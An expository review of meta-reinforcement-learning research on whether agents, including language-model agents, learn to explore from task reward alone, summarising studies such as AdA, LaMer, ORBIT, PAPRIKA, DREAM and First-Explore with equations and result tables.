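Self reward-play is an engineered push towards trying things, but it doesn't specifically reward novelty or surprise, since an agent could earn the reward by repeatedly picking up and dropping the same sphere. In a test of early training, an agent trained with the full method earned some reward on 84% of tasks after 16 billion steps. Performance fell significantly when the researchers removed self reward-play and task filtering in turn. Without any of these aids, the agent learned nothing useful.

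The third, fourth and fifth generations trained on ordinary task reward. They were much better at the games, but they had first learned from agents that were rewarded for changing things. Like HyperX, whose bonuses fade, XLand meets the looser standard for training without a bonus only in its later stages. Task reward may have preserved and refined a habit of handling objects, but the project does not show that task reward could have produced that habit.

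### Hidden rules and several attempts

DeepMind's second project is a better test. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) trained an agent called AdA (Adaptive Agent) in an extended version of XLand where objects could react with one another. For example, a rule might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube with a purple cube when the two come close together.

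In a typical training task, the agent had to trigger up to four rules in sequence to create the objects it needed. The world also contained irrelevant objects and dead-end rules, which could destroy something essential. The program hid some or all of the rules from the agent. Different goals, objects and rules could combine into more than 10⁴⁰ tasks. The researchers drew a pool of 25 billion of these for their main single-player agent.

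AdA trained in task blocks of one to six attempts, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds. As in RL², it received its previous reward as an input, and training credited actions for reward earned in later attempts. It also received the number of attempts remaining. Bauer and colleagues added no reward for intermediate steps.

"Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space" describes AdA's behaviour in detail on Wrong Pair Disappears, a task the agent had not met in training. The goal is to hold a black cube, but none exists at the start. One hidden rule creates the cube when the agent brings about the right situation, and a second destroys the objects needed to make it. The layout also has drops that the agent can't climb back up and places where it can't see far.

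In its first attempts, AdA tries different combinations of objects until it either creates the cube or reaches a dead end. A dead end spoils only the current attempt, because the objects return at the next reset and the agent can remember what went wrong. Once it has found the solution, it stops testing combinations, collects the right objects more directly, and spends more of each attempt holding the cube. When it gets eight attempts, its score on the last is close to the score of a copy trained further on the test tasks.

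AdA showed this pattern on over 80% of 1,000 new tasks generated in the same way as the training tasks, scoring higher on its last attempt when it had more attempts.

Tests with demonstrations also suggest that AdA probed to find out the rules. In one test, a better-trained agent controlled the first attempt while AdA only received the observations. On some tasks with one or two rules to discover, AdA then triggered the correct rule at once, whereas without the demonstration it tried different objects first. When the solution involved three or more rules, it tended to remember only some of them and kept exploring. AdA thus explored less when it already had the answer, as expected of an agent that explores to gain reward. The researchers based this on watching the agent and do not report counts of exploratory actions.

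### Exploring at no cost

AdA uses the information it gathers, but there is less evidence that it gives up reward to get it. Bauer and colleagues compared AdA's first-attempt scores when it had only one attempt and when it had eight. An agent that gave up early reward for information might score lower on the first of eight attempts. The scores were almost identical, even though AdA had access to the number of attempts.

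A simplified version of Wrong Pair Disappears suggests one reason. Suppose there are just two pairs of objects to try, one that makes the cube and one that ruins the attempt. With a single attempt, the agent can only guess, and it succeeds half the time. With eight attempts, its best first move is still to guess, because either result reveals the right pair. An agent that remembers the result succeeds 7.5 times out of eight on average, while one that forgets averages four. The agent gives up no reward to learn which pair is right.

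Some of the hand-written test tasks have this structure. In one, holding one of three spheres creates the goal object, and the agent has time to reach only one sphere per attempt. The best first choice is a random one.

Bauer and colleagues acknowledge that AdA's behaviour may be optimal for these tasks or may reflect a weakness in its training. They did not specifically reward AdA for giving up early reward to gain more later. They also counted the reward from every attempt and discounted later reward, which may have made the agent favour early reward. AdA is therefore stronger evidence for testing possibilities and remembering the results than for sacrificing reward to gain information. The eleven-arm bandit is far simpler but demonstrates this sacrifice better.

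### Learning as fast as people

The researchers also compared AdA with 100 human players on 30 hand-written tasks. The players first practised on 23 other tasks to learn the controls and how the games worked. Each player then tried each test task with one, two, three, five or eight attempts. This gave an average of about 19 results for each combination of task and number of attempts.

Both AdA and the human players improved with more attempts. On most tasks AdA's score rose at least as steeply as theirs, particularly over the first few attempts. The players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores and makes absolute scores harder to compare, so Bauer and colleagues also compared the results after dividing each group's scores by its own maximum.

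People and AdA differed in which of a few tasks they could solve. In one, the player had to push two objects together with a third, because touching either object directly destroyed it. People solved this task but AdA did not, probably because such situations were extremely rare in its training. AdA solved a task that people could not, which involved combining eight objects on a high plateau without knocking them off. That task probably tested control more than exploration, since its rules were visible.

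The comparison shows that AdA can adapt to a new task in about as many attempts as a person, but not that the two learn in the same way. AdA needed 100 billion training steps to be able to adapt this quickly.

### Which parts of the training mattered

Bauer and colleagues changed parts of the method and measured how this affected scores on new tasks. They present most results as curves, so the table gives the settings they compared and the direction of the effect.

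| What they changed | Settings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Type of memory | Recurrent network, the same with attention, or transformer | The plain recurrent network failed to adapt, and the transformer did best |
| Length of memory | 600 to 4,200 steps | Scores rose with length, especially with more attempts |
| Attempts per training block | Up to 6 or up to 24 | Training with up to 24 gave higher scores on later attempts |
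| Choice of training tasks | Random, or selected to suit the agent | Selection greatly improved scores |
| Number of training tasks | 200 million or 25 billion | The larger pool gave higher scores, and large networks gained most |
| Size of transformer | 6 million to 265 million parameters | Larger networks scored higher, especially with more attempts |
| Teacher for the largest network | Present or absent | Without a teacher, it did worse than a network of 23 million parameters |

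The results fit the conditions that smaller experiments identified. Agents trained with up to six attempts stopped improving after about 13 attempts. When the researchers raised the training maximum to 24 and made the memory four times as long, the agent could keep adapting for more than half an hour. A longer memory without more training attempts did not help over such long series of attempts, because training did not reward the agent for learning to use it.

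The variety of the tasks mattered as well as their number. In one comparison, the researchers kept all the goals and rules but placed every task in the same empty room, varying the starting positions of the objects to keep the total number of tasks similar. Scores in the empty room began to fall once the transformer had more than 42 million parameters, whereas scores with thousands of different landscapes were still rising at 75 million. However, the agents in this comparison had learned from different teachers, and the teacher for the empty room came from a long series of agents that began with those from the first XLand project, so it is hard to attribute the whole difference to the landscapes.

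Larger networks also need more computation to run. When Bauer and colleagues gave every size the same total amount of computation, networks with around 57 million parameters performed best. They ran each of these comparisons with only one random starting point. In a separate check with five starting points, the median score varied little (a standard deviation of at most 0.04 on a scale of roughly 0 to 1).

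AdA did much better than the agents that failed to learn Alchemy, the potion game whose mechanics inspired the hidden rules in AdA's tasks. But the breadth of tasks can't explain the whole difference, because AdA also had a larger memory, a teacher and a system for selecting tasks.

### What the designers still supplied

AdA received no reward for exploring, but its designers did a lot to help it learn. The more successful of their two systems for selecting tasks, prioritised level replay, keeps an archive of 1,000 tasks that seem likely to teach the agent something. It scores each task by the agent's errors in predicting its own future reward:

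error = |rₜ + γ × V(next step) − V(this step)|

V is the network's estimate of the reward still to come. Suppose V is 10, then the agent receives 1 point and V falls to 5. Ignoring the discount, the error is 10 − (1 + 5) = 4. A large error suggests the agent has something left to learn, so the task stays in the archive.

The system counts only errors from the last attempt in a block. The agent makes larger errors on earlier attempts because it is still exploring, so a large error on the last attempt is better evidence that it has failed to solve the task.

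The curiosity bonuses described earlier reward the agent for errors in predicting observations, whereas the score that AdA's designers chose measures errors in predicting reward. The designers also tested scores based on errors in the agent's learned model of what would happen next. One of these worked as well as the chosen score when the agent had 13 attempts at each task, but worse when it had only one.

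In AdA, the error affects which tasks the agent practises but not the reward for any action, so the agent can't get more reward by looking for surprises. The training system still steers it towards them by returning it to tasks that it predicts badly. The system could fall into a version of the television-static trap, because a task with random rewards would keep producing errors however well the agent played.

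For the first 4 billion steps of training, AdA learned partly by matching the action probabilities of a smaller teacher agent. As with distillation in the first XLand project, this raises the question of whether the agent's exploration came from a teacher that had earned reward for changing things. AdA's exploration did not, because the teacher for the main single-player agent had itself started from scratch and trained by the same method, without any extra reward for intermediate steps.

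AdA meets the looser standard, since both it and its teacher trained on task reward alone. It less clearly meets the stricter one, because the training algorithm mixes some of the uniform distribution, in which every action is equally likely, into the target that the policy learns from. The researchers describe this as a regulariser, a way to keep training stable, but it also helps preserve variety in the agent's actions.

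### Opponents that keep changing the task

An agent's opponents can also provide new challenges. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable boxes and ramps. At each step, the hiders earned 1 point if all of them were out of sight and lost 1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers earned the opposite. The hiders had the first 40% of each game to prepare, and neither team earned anything during that time. Agents lost points for going too far outside the play area, but earned none for exploring or touching objects.

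At first the hiders ran and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders began building shelters from boxes, and after another 75 million, the seekers learned to climb in using ramps. The hiders took 10 million more games to learn to lock the ramps away at the edge of the play area. The researchers expected the progression to end there, but by 380 million games the seekers had learned to use a locked ramp to climb onto a box and ride the box to the shelter. The hiders responded by locking all the boxes before they built.

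Each new strategy made the other team's strategy less effective, so the task kept changing although the rules stayed the same. Baker and colleagues call this an autocurriculum. It still depended on the designers' choices, since fewer strategies appeared when they varied the worlds less. Training also did not reach the ramp-locking stage when each update used too little data.

The researchers compared competition with training on intrinsic bonuses and found that competition led to behaviour closer to skills that matter to people, such as using tools. They also tested how well agents from each kind of training learned new tasks involving memory, navigation and building. On several of these tests, the hide-and-seek agents learned faster or scored higher than agents trained with bonuses, but the differences were not large.

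Competition can thus partly replace an exploration bonus by giving agents a reason to try something new. But this exploration happens mostly during training. A seeker that rides a box is using a trick that training on millions of earlier games built into its weights, and it can do this without investigating anything in the current game. AdA, in contrast, has to discover the hidden rules of each new task while its weights stay fixed.

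All of these agents needed training designed for the purpose. In their 2026 survey of the development of meta-learning up to AdA, Hoppmann and Scholz observe that large general-purpose models increasingly show behaviours that once required special training methods. But they add that without precise definitions and measures, it is hard to judge whether such models have really learned how to learn.

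## Do language-model agents learn to explore from task reward?

A language model can act as an agent if a program describes the situation to it in text and treats part of its reply as an action. The model may have learned something about exploring before it earns any reward, because it was pretrained to predict vast amounts of human writing.

### Bandits without extra training

In 2024 this knowledge helped models only a little. In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on bandit problems without training them for the task. In the main test, one of five arms paid out 60% of the time and the others 40%, and the model had 100 pulls. They tried dozens of combinations of prompts and settings.

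Only GPT-4 explored well, and with only one prompt, which hinted that it should balance exploration and exploitation, asked it to reason step by step, and replaced the list of past pulls with each arm's number of pulls and average payout. With the most basic prompt, in five of ten runs GPT-4 never pulled the best arm during the second half of the test. This happened in only 1% to 2% of runs with UCB and Thompson sampling. A few other prompts caused the opposite failure: GPT-4 kept pulling all the arms about equally often and never settled on the best one.

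The summary of past pulls helped GPT-4 explore. In a longer test with 200 pulls, GPT-4 never pulled the best arm during the second half in 3% of runs with the summary and 12% without it. Krishnamurthy and colleagues point out that a program can't easily write such a summary for more complicated tasks.

### Training on bandit rewards

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause in three Gemma 2 models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Given ten arms and 50 pulls, the smallest model tried 40% of the arms on average and the other two tried 65%. The models tended to settle early on the best arm they had tried.

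The largest model often failed to act on its own correct calculations. Researchers asked it to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate each arm's value and then act on the result. Its calculations identified the right arm 87% of the time. In those cases, it pulled that arm only 21% of the time and pulled the best of the arms it had already tried 58% of the time.

Schmied and colleagues then trained the two smaller models on bandits with reinforcement learning. The reward was the payout, with a penalty for replies that did not name a valid arm. Each bandit lasted 50 pulls, the model could read its recent history, and training credited each pull for later payouts, so the main conditions for learning to explore were met. The share of arms that the smallest model tried fell at first but ended training 12% higher than it began, at about half.

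The agent still explored too little. When the researchers added a bonus of 1 for pulling an untried arm, the share rose to 70% and the agent lost less reward compared with the best possible play. Models trained to imitate records of UCB did about as well as UCB itself. Duan and colleagues' recurrent network had also learned more from imitation than from reward.

### Training across several attempts

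Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, applied meta-RL to longer tasks. Their method, LaMer, gives the agent up to three attempts at the same task. After a failed attempt, a prompt asks the agent to identify its mistakes and write an improved plan. The agent can read these reflections and its earlier moves during the next attempt. The training objective is

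J(w) = E[ Σₙ 0.6ⁿ Σₜ γᵗ rₙₜ ]

where n counts attempts from 0, t counts steps within an attempt and γ discounts those steps. A success earns 10 and a failure earns 0. Leaving aside γ, a success is worth 10 on the first attempt, 6 on the second and 3.6 on the third. Training also credits each reflection for the reward in the attempt that follows.

Suppose an agent has two attempts at a task. If it plays its best guess each time, it succeeds with probability 0.5 on each attempt. If it investigates first, it succeeds with probability 0.3 on the first attempt and 0.9 on the second. If a success on the first attempt is worth 1, and a success on the second after a failure on the first is discounted by a factor of 0.6, guessing has an expected value of 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65, and investigating has 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.68. Investigating is better if the discount factor is above about 0.53.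 Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards each attempt separately, favours guessing.

Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on three tasks. In Sokoban the agent pushes boxes onto targets, in MineSweeper it uncovers safe squares on a board with hidden mines, and in Webshop it searches a simulated online shop for a product that fits a description. The baseline was GiGPO, the strongest of the ordinary reinforcement-learning methods they tried. Both methods used 24 attempts per task for each update. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved at least once.

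| Task | Training | One attempt | Two attempts | Three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Ordinary RL | 41.6 | 43.6 | 44.1 |
| Sokoban | LaMer | 42.4 | 52.0 | 55.9 |
| MineSweeper | Ordinary RL | 52.0 | 54.9 | 55.1 |
| MineSweeper | LaMer | 44.1 | 66.4 | 74.4 |
| Webshop | Ordinary RL | 73.4 | 74.6 | 75.2 |
| Webshop | LaMer | 67.8 | 84.4 | 89.1 |

With three attempts, LaMer was ahead by 11.8 percentage points on Sokoban, 19.3 on MineSweeper and 13.9 on Webshop. (The paper's abstract swaps the last two figures.) The advantage came from recovering after failure. On its second attempt, LaMer's agent solved 40% of the MineSweeper boards it had failed on its first, compared with 6% for the ordinary agent.

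The ordinary agent had no access to its earlier attempts in this comparison. When the researchers gave it the same memory and reflections at test time, its three-attempt scores became 47.9 on Sokoban, 60.4 on MineSweeper and 74.0 on Webshop. LaMer then led by 8.0, 14.0 and 15.1 points, respectively.

Giving more credit to later attempts did not always help. A discount of 0.6 gave the best results on Sokoban and Webshop, while a higher value, such as 0.9, worked better on MineSweeper. LaMer kept its lead on harder versions of the games, though on MineSweeper with the most mines the lead was only 5 points. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, Jiang and colleagues left two kinds of chore out of training. LaMer's agent succeeded at 81.0% of the tasks that involved cooling an object, compared with 58.1% for ordinary training, and at 50.2% of those that involved moving two objects,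 compared with 36.0%.

### How much of LaMer's gain is exploration?

In Sokoban, the agent can see the whole board and the prompt explains the rules, so a better second attempt comes from correcting a bad plan. MineSweeper and Webshop are better tests of exploration because the agent has to find out where the mines are or what the shop sells.

LaMer's way of counting success rewards variety as well as information gathering. A task block ends at the first success, so the agent needs to succeed only once. If a task has ten equally plausible solutions and only one works, an agent that makes the same choice three times succeeds 10% of the time. An agent that chooses at random each time succeeds 27% of the time, and one that remembers its failures and avoids them succeeds 30% of the time. In this example, varying the choice accounts for 17 of the 20 percentage points gained, and remembering failures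 adds only 3.

Jiang and colleagues measured variety by sampling many attempts at the same task and calculating the entropy of the move sequences. The untrained model had the highest entropy. Ordinary reinforcement learning greatly reduced it, and LaMer reduced it less. LaMer therefore preserved some of the variety the model already had, which is different from creating exploration. Variety alone was not enough to perform well, since the untrained model solved only 8.6% of MineSweeper boards in three attempts.

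LaMer's lower first-attempt scores on MineSweeper and Webshop could mean that the agent gave up early success for information, or they could be a side effect of more varied play. When the researchers repeated the MineSweeper experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, LaMer's agent scored higher than the ordinary agent on the first attempt too (47.7% to 39.1%), so that experiment shows no sacrifice of early success.

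The written reflections are a second change, separate from the objective. Jiang and colleagues tested how much the reflections contributed by changing what the agent could remember from earlier attempts.

| What the agent remembers | Sokoban | MineSweeper | Webshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier moves only | 34.8 | 69.5 | 89.3 |
| Reflections only | 56.4 | 80.5 | 92.8 |
| Both | 55.9 | 74.4 | 89.1 |

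Without reflections, LaMer did worse on Sokoban than ordinary reinforcement learning. But it still beat the agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning by a wide margin on the two tasks with hidden information, even when that agent had memory and reflections. The second result is the study's best evidence that training across attempts helps agents use what they find out, though it doesn't show whether they also became better at choosing what to find out.

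### Newer versions of the experiment

In *MAGE*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with the same model but let it reason at length before acting, a mode that Jiang and colleagues had switched off. LaMer's advantage mostly disappeared. Ordinary reinforcement learning scored higher on Sokoban, 71.9% to 68.8%, and on Webshop, 79.7% to 70.3%, while LaMer was slightly ahead on ALFWorld. Yang and colleagues were promoting their own method, so they may have tuned LaMer less carefully than its designers did. But the result suggests that LaMer's benefits depend on how well the model can already reason.

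Their method, MAGE, rewards each attempt for its improvement on the one before. If an agent fails once and then succeeds twice, the rewards are 0, 1 and 0. Before discounting, the rewards add up to the score on the last attempt, so the agent loses little by using earlier attempts to explore. MAGE scored 77.3% on Sokoban and 100% on Webshop. It also uses written reflections. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses them too, and reports relative improvements of 9.2% to 19.3% for search agents across eight benchmarks.

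*Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) removed two of the complications in LaMer. Its method, ORBIT, does not ask for reflections, and it counts successes over all three attempts instead of stopping at the first success. An agent that succeeds early can therefore earn more reward by reusing what it learned. The researchers trained Qwen3 models on five games, including Wordle and Blackjack, and tested them on two others: a maze in which the agent could see only its immediate surroundings, and Mastermind, in which it had to work out a hidden sequence from feedback on its guesses.

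After training across attempts, the 8-billion-parameter model solved 55% of the mazes on its third attempt, compared with 45% after ordinary reinforcement learning on the same five games and 22% before training. On Mastermind, training across attempts raised its success rate from 27% to 59%, while ordinary training lowered it to 21%.

Lin and colleagues also counted how many new positions the agent visited in the maze after a failed first attempt. The untrained model visited 1.64 on average, the agent with ordinary training 4.11 and ORBIT's agent 4.69. So about four fifths of the increase also appeared with ordinary training, which did not reward an attempt for information that helped in later ones. This is not very surprising, because the training games all involved hidden information, so the agent already had to search within a single attempt. The count is only a rough measure of exploration,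 since an agent can reach new positions without learning anything useful.

ORBIT comes close to meeting the stricter standard for training without a bonus, since it rewarded only success and switched off the entropy term. But each update could raise an action's probability slightly more than it could lower one, which may have helped preserve variety. The system prompt also instructed the agent to use information from earlier attempts to succeed faster, so the agent did not have to discover that strategy from reward.

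Averaged over ORBIT's two test games, a trained 14-billion-parameter model matched GPT-5.2, a much more capable general model that had no special training for them. But this comparison doesn't cover bandits, and newer models have since replaced GPT-5.2. The failures that Krishnamurthy and colleagues found in 2024 are therefore a poor guide to what the strongest current models can do.

### Learning from the agent's own best attempts

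In *Training a Generally Curious Agent*, Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) introduced an approach called PAPRIKA. They built ten groups of text tasks that require an agent to gather information, including twenty questions, Battleship, a murder mystery, customer service and a bandit problem. Llama 3.1 8B attempted most of the training tasks 20 times each, with settings chosen to vary the attempts.

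For each task, the researchers paired the best attempt, meaning the success that took the fewest turns, with a randomly chosen attempt that had failed or taken much longer. They first trained the model to imitate good attempts and then trained it on about 5,000 of these pairs. The second stage increases

log[π(best) / π₀(best)] − log[π(worse) / π₀(worse)]

where π is the probability that the model being trained gives to the agent's side of an attempt, and π₀ is the probability that the model gave it before this stage. The model thus becomes more likely to act as it did in the better attempt.

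PAPRIKA has no bonus for novelty or learning, but it favours good questions because it prefers short successes. In twenty questions, asking whether the answer is an animal may rule out half the possibilities, while asking whether it is an apple usually rules out one. Tajwar and colleagues contrast this with intrinsic motivation, because their agent learns to gather only the information it needs for the task. The varied sampling is exploration during training, so PAPRIKA meets only the looser standard.

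Training on all ten groups raised the average success rate by 47% relative to its original value. To test transfer, the researchers trained the model on nine groups and tested it on the tenth. Transfer to Mastermind was minimal, but success on the bandit rose from 42.25% to 62.25% even though the model had not trained on bandits. In this bandit, the agent makes 20 pulls and then names the best arm, and only the final answer counts. The task therefore tests whether an agent gathers and uses information well, but not whether it will give up reward to do so.

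An optional system that chose which tasks the model practised did use an exploration bonus. It used the upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm to try different groups of tasks and find those where the model's results varied most. In a test on the game twenty questions, this raised the success rate by 1.4 percentage points compared with choosing tasks at random.

Tajwar and colleagues acknowledge that PAPRIKA depends on the starting model already behaving well some of the time. If the model makes a useful test in 2% of its attempts, there is a 33% chance that at least one of 20 attempts will include one. If it does so once in 10,000 attempts, the chance is 0.2%, and training will rarely have an example to reinforce.

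### What the model already knew

That dependence makes it hard to say that exploration emerged from reward. Human writing is full of people asking questions, testing explanations and looking for things, in sources such as repair forums, laboratory reports and textbook accounts of bandit algorithms. If a pretrained model starts to explore after training on task reward, it may have learned from the reward that exploring is worthwhile, or the reward may have strengthened a habit it had picked up from text.

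There is plenty of evidence that models have such habits and knowledge before this training. GPT-4 explored well in a bandit task when given the right prompt, and Gemma 2 could calculate which arm UCB would choose. Lampinen and colleagues found that a model trained only to predict text could run experiments after reading a few examples with explanations. Lin and colleagues describe their agent summarizing its failed routes through a maze and then deliberately taking a new one. They attribute this to the training objective alone, but people write about their mistakes in the same way, so the agent may have learned the behaviour from text and the objective may only have made it more common.

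A fairly simple control could show whether an agent learned to explore from reward or by imitation. Researchers would train two copies of the same pretrained model with the same prompts, games, rewards and number of attempts. One copy would play the same game throughout a task block, while the other would get a new game after every attempt. Both would start with the same habits and get the same practice at reading long records of past attempts, but only the first could earn reward by using information from an earlier attempt.

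The researchers would then test both copies on games that stay the same and count how often each gives up a chance of immediate success to learn something it uses later. If the first copy does this more often, the difference must come from the reward. If both do it equally often, pretraining or the prompt more likely explains the behavior. Lin and colleagues' ordinary agent is close to the second copy, but it trained on single attempts, so it also had less practice at using a long record.

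This control would show whether reward taught the model when to explore, but not whether reward created the behaviour. To test that, the researchers would also need to measure how often the model explored before training. They could use a text version of the eleven-arm bandit and sample the untrained model's first pull thousands of times. A model choosing at random would pull the informative arm about 9% of the time, often enough for reward to reinforce that choice. A longer experiment, with several steps that the untrained model almost never carries out in the right order, would be a more demanding test. Starting from random weights would remove the influence of human text, but the model would almost never write a valid move, so it would have hardly any reward to learn from.

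## When does task reward alone fail to produce exploration?

Training on task reward may never teach an agent that starts from random weights to explore, even on tasks where exploring is the best strategy. The agent can't use information yet, so at first it gains nothing from finding it. A pretrained language model can already make some use of information before it earns its first reward.

### The coupling problem

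In *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices*, Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) describe the coupling problem, in which learning to explore and learning to do the task depend on each other. Their example is a robot chef that has to cook in unfamiliar kitchens. In each kitchen, the chef gets one episode to look around and then has to prepare a meal, and only the meal is rewarded. If it can't cook yet, it fails whether or not it has found the ingredients, so the reward gives it no reason to look for them. But if it doesn't find the ingredients, it never gets to practise cooking.

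Suppose the chef finds the ingredients with probability e and can then cook with them with probability c, so its chance of making a meal is e × c. If both are 0.05, raising e by 0.1 adds only half a percentage point to that chance, compared with nine points if c were 0.9. Early in training, when c is low, reward therefore only weakly favours exploring, and chance variations in reward can easily hide the effect.

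Liu and colleagues built a small grid version of the kitchen. Each of three fridges held one of four ingredients, and the agent could identify the ingredient only by taking it out. In the second episode, the agent had to put two ingredients into a pot in the right order. Wrong ingredients reduced its reward.

One agent used E-RL², the variant of RL² that ignores rewards from the exploratory episode. It looked in the fridges only some of the time and did barely better than an agent that never explored. Looking in the fridges didn't reduce the reward this agent was trained on, so the need to give up early reward can't explain the failure.

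### Giving exploration its own objective

The method that Liu and colleagues propose, DREAM, trains one policy to cook and another to explore. Every training kitchen has an identification number, which the cooking policy receives. It can therefore learn where the ingredients are in each kitchen without having to search. An encoder network first turns the number into a code z, and training penalizes the code for containing information that cooking doesn't require:

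cooking objective = expected reward − λ × I(z; μ)

Here μ is the kitchen's number, I measures how much information z carries about μ, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The code should keep the contents of the fridges and drop the colour of the walls.

The exploring policy doesn't receive the number. A decoder network guesses z from what the explorer has seen so far, and the explorer earns reward when the guess improves:

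exploration reward = log q(z | history after the step) − log q(z | history before it) − k

where q is the probability that the decoder gives to the correct code and k is a small charge for each step. Suppose the code records only which of four ingredients a fridge holds. Opening the fridge raises q from 1/4 to 1, which earns about 1.39 before the charge. Opening it again or inspecting the wallpaper earns nothing and still incurs the charge. In a new kitchen, where the number would mean nothing, the cooking policy uses the decoder's guess.

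DREAM's exploration policy can learn what information to look for even if the policy that performs the task can't use that information yet. In a cooking task, DREAM learned to check each fridge in the first episode and go straight to the right ones in the second, including in a kitchen left out of training. The E-RL² agent's returns were 3.8 times lower.

In a harder test, the agent saw only images and had to collect a key or a block of the right colour, which was shown on a sign on the far side of a barrier. The right object earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1. If the three possible colours are equally likely, an agent that guesses without reading the sign loses a third of a point on average. It does better to collect nothing, but then reading the sign doesn't increase its reward.

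Only DREAM learned to read the sign. The agents trained end to end, which used the final reward to learn both how to explore and how to use what they found, all settled on avoiding the objects. According to the Stanford AI Lab's account of the work, this happened even when they could observe rewards during the exploratory episode.

Liu and colleagues report 90% higher returns than earlier methods. However, they designed the tasks to require exploration and used only three random seeds. The identification numbers alone don't explain the advantage, because another method, IMPORT, also used them in training and did worse than E-RL² at cooking.

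### When exploring costs reward at first

*First-Explore, then Exploit* (Norman and Clune, 2023) describes a second way training can fail, when exploring lowers immediate reward and makes up for the loss only if the agent reliably uses what it learns.

One of their tasks is a maze with three places to visit. Each place gives 1 with probability 0.3 and −1 otherwise, and the agent can collect from only one place per episode. The first visit to an unknown place loses 0.4 on average. With four episodes in total, the agent can return to a good place three times, which adds 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 on average. Exploring is therefore worth 0.5 to an agent that always returns to a good place.

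Now suppose that an agent early in training returns only a fraction q of the time and otherwise does nothing. Exploring is worth

−0.4 + 0.9q

which is negative until q exceeds 0.44. At q = 0.2, the agent loses 0.22 by exploring, whereas standing still costs nothing. Training teaches it to stand still, and it then never finds a good place to practise returning to.

Norman and Clune's First-Explore avoids this by training two policies. The exploit policy learns from its episodes that match or beat the best score so far in the task block. The explore policy learns from an episode of its own if the exploit policy then beats that score. The explore policy's own losses don't count against it, so it can't learn from them to stop exploring. After training, the researchers choose how many episodes the agent explores before it switches to the exploit policy.

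They compared this method with RL², VariBAD and HyperX on the maze and on two other tasks, using versions where exploring at first meant getting less reward and versions where it didn't. In the ten-armed bandit, one arm always gave the same reward, and the other nine had average rewards that varied around 0. In the treasure rooms, the agent moved blindly around a grid with eight hidden objects, some of which could reduce its reward.

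| Task | First-Explore | RL² | VariBAD | HyperX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit, fixed arm pays 0 | 128.4 | 117.9 | not reported | not reported |
| Bandit, fixed arm pays 0.5 | 127.7 | 56.1 | not reported | not reported |
| Treasure rooms, average object worth 1 | 11.1 | 7.2 | 9.6 | 7.5 |
| Treasure rooms, average object worth −1 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Maze | 0.47 | 0 | 0 | 0.07 |

In the bandit, raising the fixed arm's payoff from 0 to 0.5 improved one option without making the others worse, yet RL²'s score fell by more than half. In four of five training runs, the agent learned to pull only that arm, earning exactly 50 over 100 pulls. In the maze, RL² and VariBAD agents learned to spin on the spot in every run. The best possible score in the maze is at most 0.64, so First-Explore came fairly close to it.

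HyperX's novelty bonus didn't solve the problem. In the costly treasure rooms, its agent moved around more than the others but learned to stay still as the bonus shrank to zero. Training it for ten times as long produced the same result more slowly.

First-Explore, by contrast, has no bonus for novelty or information. Its explore policy learns from the task reward that another policy earns. Training does give extra weight to less likely actions to preserve variety, so First-Explore meets only the looser standard for training without a bonus. Norman and Clune also warn that a robot chef trained this way could endanger people while trying a new recipe, because penalties have little effect on its explore policy.

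End-to-end training can sometimes produce exploration even when the agent must give up reward to explore. Wang and colleagues' agent learned to do this in the eleven-arm bandit, and a similar calculation suggests why. Ignoring discounting, an agent that pulls candidate arms at random earns 7.0 over five pulls. If it pulls the informative arm first and then picks the target with probability q on each of the remaining four pulls, it earns 0.55 + 4 × (1 + 4q). This is the better strategy once q exceeds about 0.15, and random guessing already gives a q of 0.10. The agent therefore only had to become slightly better than chance at using the information before pulling the informative arm increased its total reward. The entropy term probably also helped by keeping the agent from abandoning that arm before then.

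### Is a reward for information about the task still a bonus?

DREAM's exploration reward is an intrinsic bonus, since its designers added it to reward information gain, but it is selective. Liu and colleagues prove that, if the exploratory episode is long enough and training succeeds, DREAM's two policies together earn as much reward as an agent told the task from the start, which a novelty bonus does not guarantee.

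The reward still differs from the value of information because it depends on how much the explorer learns about the code, not on how much extra reward that knowledge will bring. So apart from the fixed penalty per step, the explorer has no reason to stop early when only one low-reward meal remains to be cooked.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *MetaCURE*, use a similar reward and explicitly call it intrinsic. Two networks predict what the agent will observe next. One knows which task the agent is in, and the other has only the agent's history to go on. The reward is the difference between their predictions:

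intrinsic reward = log p(outcome | task, situation, action) − log p(outcome | history, action)

Suppose a goal is equally likely to be in any of ten places. The network that is given the task predicts the result of each visit with certainty, while the other network assigns a probability of 0.1 to finding the goal in the first place the agent visits. Finding the goal there gives a reward of log(1/0.1), or about 2.30, and finding nothing gives log(1/0.9), or about 0.11. Watching a coin toss gives no reward, because information about the task doesn't help predict the toss.

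MetaCURE avoids the television-static trap because its intrinsic reward is the prediction error of a network that doesn't know the task minus the error of one that does. In a test with a region of pure noise, the error of the network that knew the task stayed high, averaging 1.312 late in training, but the intrinsic reward there was close to zero, at −0.006. Early in training, the reward behaves more like ordinary curiosity, because the network that knows the task learns faster, so the difference is mostly the other network's error.

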